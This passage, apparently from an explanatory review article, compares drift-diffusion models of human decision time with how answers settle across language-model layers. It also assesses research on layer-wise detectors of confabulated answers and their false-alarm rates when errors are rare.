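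The researchers also scored how well each model suits early exit, and larger models tended to score higher. But the score is a poor guide to how many layers a model can actually skip. Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B score 0.52 and 0.51, although Llama2-7B could skip almost 50 times as many layers on exam questions.

Small savings from early exit don't prove that answers settle late. The stopping rule compares logits for the whole vocabulary, so a layer can already favour the eventual answer and still fail the test. Extra training for early exit can also improve the results.

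In almost all the models, the similarity between a layer's internal state and the final state varied little from input to input. How processing develops with depth therefore depends mostly on the model, whereas human response time depends heavily on the question. This agrees with the earlier finding that wrong answers settle only slightly later than right ones.

### Which clock passes which test

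Testing the third prediction requires answers of equal difficulty that take different amounts of time. Researchers can get these from reasoning models by asking the same question repeatedly. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, described earlier, models wrote more tokens on their wrong attempts. Length therefore passes this test, although the people in that study spent less time on their errors. Repeating a question doesn't help with depth, because the same prompt takes the same path through the layers. Researchers would need many different inputs of equal difficulty, such as the images in the contrast task.

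| Prediction | Depth | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker evidence takes longer | Barely, as answers settle at similar layers | Yes on average, but extra steps may explain it |
| A stricter bound buys accuracy | Only with an added exit rule, and with little to save in most newer models | Often, but effort settings are not bounds on evidence |
| Slow answers deserve less confidence at equal difficulty | Not tested | Yes, in repeated attempts at the same problem |

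Repeated sampling passes the first two tests by construction if the user stops once one answer has a large enough lead. It also passes the third when the split between answers varies from question to question, because a slow result suggests that no answer is much more probable than the others under the model. But the accumulator here is the user's counting rule, not a process inside the model.

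## Do accumulation measures detect confabulated answers?

A model's trajectory towards an answer helps to detect confabulation only if it contains information that the final state lacks. The final logits already separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and reading them takes almost no compute. A detector that uses the trajectory therefore has to do more than beat chance; it has to beat a detector that uses the final state on the same questions. For a fair comparison, researchers who train the trajectory detector on thousands of labelled answers should train the final-state detector on them too.

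### Why the endpoint is hard to beat

In the simplest diffusion model, no trajectory detector can pass this test. Suppose the drift v is either +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the noise s is 1, and the decision ends at a fixed time. A small change dx in the decision variable then adds

2 × 0.5 × dx / s² = dx

to the log odds that the drift is positive. The changes add up to x, so the log odds at the end are simply x. The probability that the drift is positive is 95% at x = 3 and 62% at x = 0.5, whatever route x took. A path that rises by 1 three times ends at 3, and so does one that falls by 1 and then rises by 2 twice. Both deserve 95% confidence.

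The same holds for recognising a guess. A path that ends at x after time T is exp(0.5x − 0.125T) times as probable with a drift of 0.5 as with zero drift, and this ratio depends only on x and T.

If the path adds information about the drift beyond what the endpoint gives, at least one assumption of the simple model is wrong. The noise may differ between questions. With noise of s = 2, an endpoint of 3 justifies only 68% confidence, and a jagged path would reveal the higher noise. Or the drift may change with depth, for example if early layers determine the format of the answer and only later ones compare the options. Some layers should then count more than others, but the endpoint weights them all equally. A successful trajectory detector would therefore be evidence for a more complicated process than the drift diffusion model.

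In a language model, "endpoint" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the final probability or the vector of thousands of numbers used to compute it. A detector could outperform the final probability by using other information in that vector, even if the path adds nothing. To show that the path matters, a detector that uses the path has to outperform one trained on the whole final vector.

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) gives an example of what an endpoint could miss. At the first false step in a reasoning trace, the model's internal state can move away from the region typical of correct steps. It may move back towards that region in later steps, although the mistake is still in the text.

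### Uncertainty at every layer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures how uncertain a model is at each layer. It applies the logit lens to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and computes the entropy of each prediction. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, this gives 96 numbers per answer. A small classifier then learns from labelled examples which patterns go with false answers.

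The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, with equal numbers of true and false answers. TriLens had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 and was the best of seven methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer's tokens are, scored only 0.53 to 0.75.

The paper's results also allow a closer comparison with the endpoint in four combinations, where the last layer was the most informative single layer of the residual stream. The table shows the AUROC for the last layer's entropy alone, the residual stream's entropy at all layers, and the full method. HotpotQA questions require several facts from a text, while the model answers TriviaQA from memory.

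| Model | Questions | Last layer only | Residual stream, all layers | Full TriLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The path beats this endpoint every time, though the endpoint here is a single untrained number. The earlier layers add less on TriviaQA, which is closer to the situation where models confabulate. TriLens also beat a classifier trained on full internal states in every combination except Qwen on TriviaQA, where the classifier reached 0.83.

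Whether TriLens measures accumulation is less clear. Yang and colleagues also measured how far each layer's prediction was from the final layer's, which describes more directly how an answer settles. On Llama-3-8B, this distance gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, and adding it to the entropies made practically no difference.

TriLens scores a finished answer by running it through the model. In HaluEval, one of the four question sets, ChatGPT wrote the false answers, so the tested model had not made those errors itself. Gemma 3 27B rejected invented errors more easily than its own, so performance on such answers may overstate how well a detector would catch a model's own confabulations.

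### The shape of the path

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) examines direction instead of entropy. It treats the output of the small network in each layer as a step and adds the steps into a path. One of its eleven features is coherence, the distance from start to finish divided by the total length of the steps. The two example paths above both end at 3, but the first has a coherence of 3/3 = 1 and the second 3/5 = 0.6. Other features measure whether a step reinforces or opposes the running total, and how early the path points towards its endpoint.

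In the simple diffusion model, coherence would be useless for judging an answer. The researchers tested whether such features help predict errors in nine open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, using five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. A linear classifier combined the features with the final probability of the chosen letter.

Their main measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve, not AUROC. They rank answers by confidence, calculate the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average these rates. With three right answers and one wrong one, the result is 0.06 if the wrong answer ranks last and 0.52 if it ranks first.

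Using the path improved on the final probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question set, and the path features alone did so in 35. The gains were largest where the final probability worked badly. On MMLU exam questions, the measure improved from 0.505 to 0.287 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 0.111 to 0.109 in Qwen2.5-14B.

Part of the gain may come from training, because the classifier learned from about 8,000 labelled answers per question set while the final probability used none. However, the classifier also separated right answers from wrong ones better among answers with similar final probabilities. The path features therefore contain information that the final probability lacks, but the last layer's vector might contain it too. Eusebi and colleagues compared their features with a classifier trained on the internal states of all layers, but not with one trained on the last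 layer alone.

The pattern that marks an error also depends on the task. In questions about summaries, errors were associated with large late steps that departed from the running total. In reading comprehension, they were associated with sideways movement in the middle layers. The researchers describe the summary errors as premature commitment followed by a late correction. Yet on the same questions, their classifier rates an answer as less likely to be wrong if its path already points towards its endpoint halfway through. Classifiers trained on other tasks detected errors better than the final probability did only in some cases, so there is no sign yet of a general pattern for guessing.

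### When the text lacks the answer

A model can also confabulate because the text it was given doesn't contain the answer. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, use the example of a story about a fish called Asta. The story includes the fish's name but not whether the characters were excited, so a model asked whether they were excited should decline to answer.

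Their measure needs no training. At each layer, they use the model's output matrix to find how probable the words of the question are, with and without the story. If the story raises the typical probability of a word from 1/8 to 1/4, it supplies one bit of usable information at that layer. They add up this information over all layers and treat a low total as a sign that the question has no answer in the story.

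In models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, the total separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than the last layer alone or semantic entropy did. In a further test, the total classified 74.8% of cases correctly on one question set, against 51.8% for the last layer, and 55.9% against 55.2% on another. The last-layer figures in this test come from a different probing method, so the number of layers isn't the only difference.

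The total also differs from a usual accumulator because the residual stream already keeps a running sum, so adding the readings from every layer counts early contributions repeatedly. If the readings were linear, the first of 32 layers would count 32 times as much as the last. The total's advantage over the last layer's reading therefore suggests that unequal weights help, which the simple diffusion model rules out. But the measure describes how well a story fits a question before any answer exists, so it may not help with questions that a model answers from memory.

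### Using the path to change an answer

*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) uses changes in answer scores across layers to correct wrong answers instead of flagging them. It takes a list of candidate answers and scores each one at every layer with the logit lens. For one question to Qwen3-14B, the true answer scored highest until the last layer, where "21 years old" scored higher. TRACE chose the ranking from layer 31, which restored the true answer.

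TRACE chooses how to score the candidates based on how their scores change across layers and on properties of the model's weights. It can use the layer with the clearest ranking, mix the final scores with a summary of several layers, reverse the influence of that summary, or return to the earliest scores. With the same settings throughout, it raised accuracy for each of 15 models (1 to 120 billion parameters) on each of three benchmarks, by 12.3 percentage points on average.

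These gains are weaker evidence for knowledge in the middle layers than they appear. For six of the models, TRACE can fall back on layer 0, where no attention block has combined the words. A candidate's score there depends almost entirely on its own wording, so any gain from this fallback can't come from evidence about the question.

Some starting accuracies were also below chance. HaluEval pairs a true answer with a false one, so guessing should give 50%. On its summaries, Gemma-3-1B improved from 30.2% to 77.4%, but reversing all its original choices would have given 69.8%. Phi-4-Reasoning improved from 26% to 56%, while reversal would have given 74%. Part of TRACE's improvement may therefore come from correcting a preference for the style of the false summaries. TRACE also needs a list of candidate answers, which a user who asks an open question doesn't have.

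### Detectors under stricter controls

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested whether detectors find false answers or just recognise how a dataset's authors wrote them. They ran 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and four of the methods on two datasets with 11 other open-weight models. Four of the six datasets supply ready-made true and false answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers in the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as freely generated and labelled afterwards. RAGTruth tests whether answers are faithful to source texts.

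As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured the overlap in wording between the false and the reference answers, without using a language model. This reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. TriLens scored 0.91 to 0.93 on HaluEval, so wording alone could account for that result, although the two studies prepared the data differently. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested one of their own detectors on freely generated answers to HaluEval questions, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

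The table shows the AUROC of several methods with Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average log probability of the tokens | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Change of direction between two layers, untrained | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| One layer, trained | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Differences between four layers, trained | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
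| Three of these layers without differences, trained | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

Most methods that need no labelled answers scored between 0.50 and 0.68 on HaluBench, a range the researchers call near chance. Trained probes scored about 0.91. Using wording alone gave 0.77, so the probes' success may not come entirely from the model's internal states.

The trained probes failed on RAGTruth. The researchers write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results include 0.78 for a trained detector that compares internal states across ten samples, and 0.39 for another method. Unless the 0.78 is a mistake, RAGTruth is very hard for these methods but not impossible.

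*PARALLAX* also tests whether changes in a model's internal states between layers add information beyond the states themselves. One probe received the differences between the states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, along with the size and angle of each change. Another received the concatenated states at 60%, 70% and 80%. Averaged over 12 models, the probe using differences had an AUROC of 0.669 on TruthfulQA and 0.879 on HaluBench, compared with 0.718 and 0.883 for the probe using the states.

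Differences were therefore no better than plain states, but this doesn't show that the path is irrelevant, because a linear probe given two layers can subtract one from the other. Comparing probes on several layers with probes on one is a more informative test. A probe on a single layer averaged 0.706 and 0.879, almost as high as the probe on three. In Llama-3.3-70B, using all four layers instead of the best single one raised the AUROC by 0.011 on TruthfulQA and 0.017 on HaluBench. A well-chosen layer thus contains nearly all the information these probes could use, although the best layer came somewhat before the last.

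*PARALLAX* did not test TriLens, the path features of Eusebi and colleagues, layer-wise usable information or TRACE, so it doesn't refute them directly. But it does show that they need three controls: freely generated answers, a text-only baseline and a trained probe on one layer.

A detector may also respond to difficult questions rather than bad answers. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a detector given only the question outperforms earlier methods in most settings. Such a detector is useful for deciding when to look something up, but it gives the same score to a lucky guess and a wrong answer to the same question.

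Detection also gets worse when the subject changes. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that all the geometric measures it tested were related to incorrectness, but they responded to different features of false answers and worked less well across subjects. A simple normalisation raised their AUROC on mixed subjects by 0.34 to 0.40. In *PARALLAX*'s transfer experiment, the probe on layer differences reached 0.80 when trained and tested on HaluBench, but only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other datasets.

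### Unstable errors and errors that settle early

False answers can follow different kinds of paths through a model's layers. In *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "confused" hallucinations, in which the model's internal processing is unstable, from "stubborn" ones, in which the layers converge too early. Their detector, GHOST, relies mainly on instability but also uses early convergence and the output probabilities. It outperformed other detectors based on internal states in tests that included HaluEval and RAGTruth. *PARALLAX* did not test GHOST, so it is unclear whether the RAGTruth result would hold under the same controls.

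In a drift diffusion model, a confused error resembles a decision with little or no drift, and a stubborn error resembles a strong drift towards the wrong answer. Instability is a natural warning sign of a confused error. Early convergence is harder to interpret as a sign of a stubborn error, because a language model may also settle early on an answer it knows well, and a detector that flagged every early decision would flag many of the model's best answers.

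*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors based on learned associations overlap with true answers in the model's internal states, whereas errors without this basis are clearly separate. It concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. This makes firmly stored false beliefs, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, hard to detect.

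In *PARALLAX*, a detector based on variation between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluBench but 0.27 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. False answers on TruthfulQA varied less than true ones, so the detector rated them as more reliable. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.73, but a user would have to know beforehand that the question concerned a popular myth.

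False beliefs limit the AUROC that even a perfect detector of confabulations can reach across all errors. Suppose false beliefs make up a fifth of a model's errors and have the same distribution of scores as true answers, while every confabulation scores worse than every true answer. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A lower AUROC could come from missed confabulations or a larger share of false beliefs, and the single figure doesn't show which.

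Disturbing the model may reveal some stubborn errors that its path does not. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proposes measuring how sharply the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, curves around an answer. The curvature was on average 2.5 times as large for stubborn errors as for robust facts. The paper attributes these errors to overfitting on sparse or noisy patterns in the training data. A misconception that appears in thousands of texts is not sparse, so this method might miss it.

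The stability of answers to the same question can also vary between models. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) sorts errors into two groups, "ghost" and "flickering", by comparing sampled answers. Of 347 questions that two models got wrong, 198 fell into different groups depending on the model. A detector tuned to one model's usual kind of error may therefore work less well on another.

### False alarms when errors are rare

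Most of these tests use about equal numbers of true and false answers, whereas a good model is usually right. Take a detector with an AUROC of 0.91, like the best probes on HaluBench, and assume that its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for true and false answers. If the user sets the threshold so that it flags 10% of true answers, it catches about 73% of false ones. Among 1,000 answers, this gives:

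| Share of answers that are false | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 365 | 50 | 88% |
| 20% | 146 | 80 | 65% |
| 5% | 37 | 95 | 28% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The AUROC is the same in every row, but when only 5% of answers are false, nearly three out of four warnings are false alarms. A stricter threshold that flags 1% of true answers would produce about 10 false alarms instead of 95, but would catch only 17 of the 50 false answers. With an AUROC of 0.57, the top of the range that *PARALLAX* gives for RAGTruth, a detector that flags 10% of true answers would catch only about 15% of false ones.

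Whether such a detector is useful depends on what a flag triggers. If it triggers an automatic search, running 132 searches to find 37 errors may be worthwhile when each search takes little time. If it makes the model withhold its answer, the user loses 95 correct answers to avoid 37 errors, and still receives the other 13 errors.
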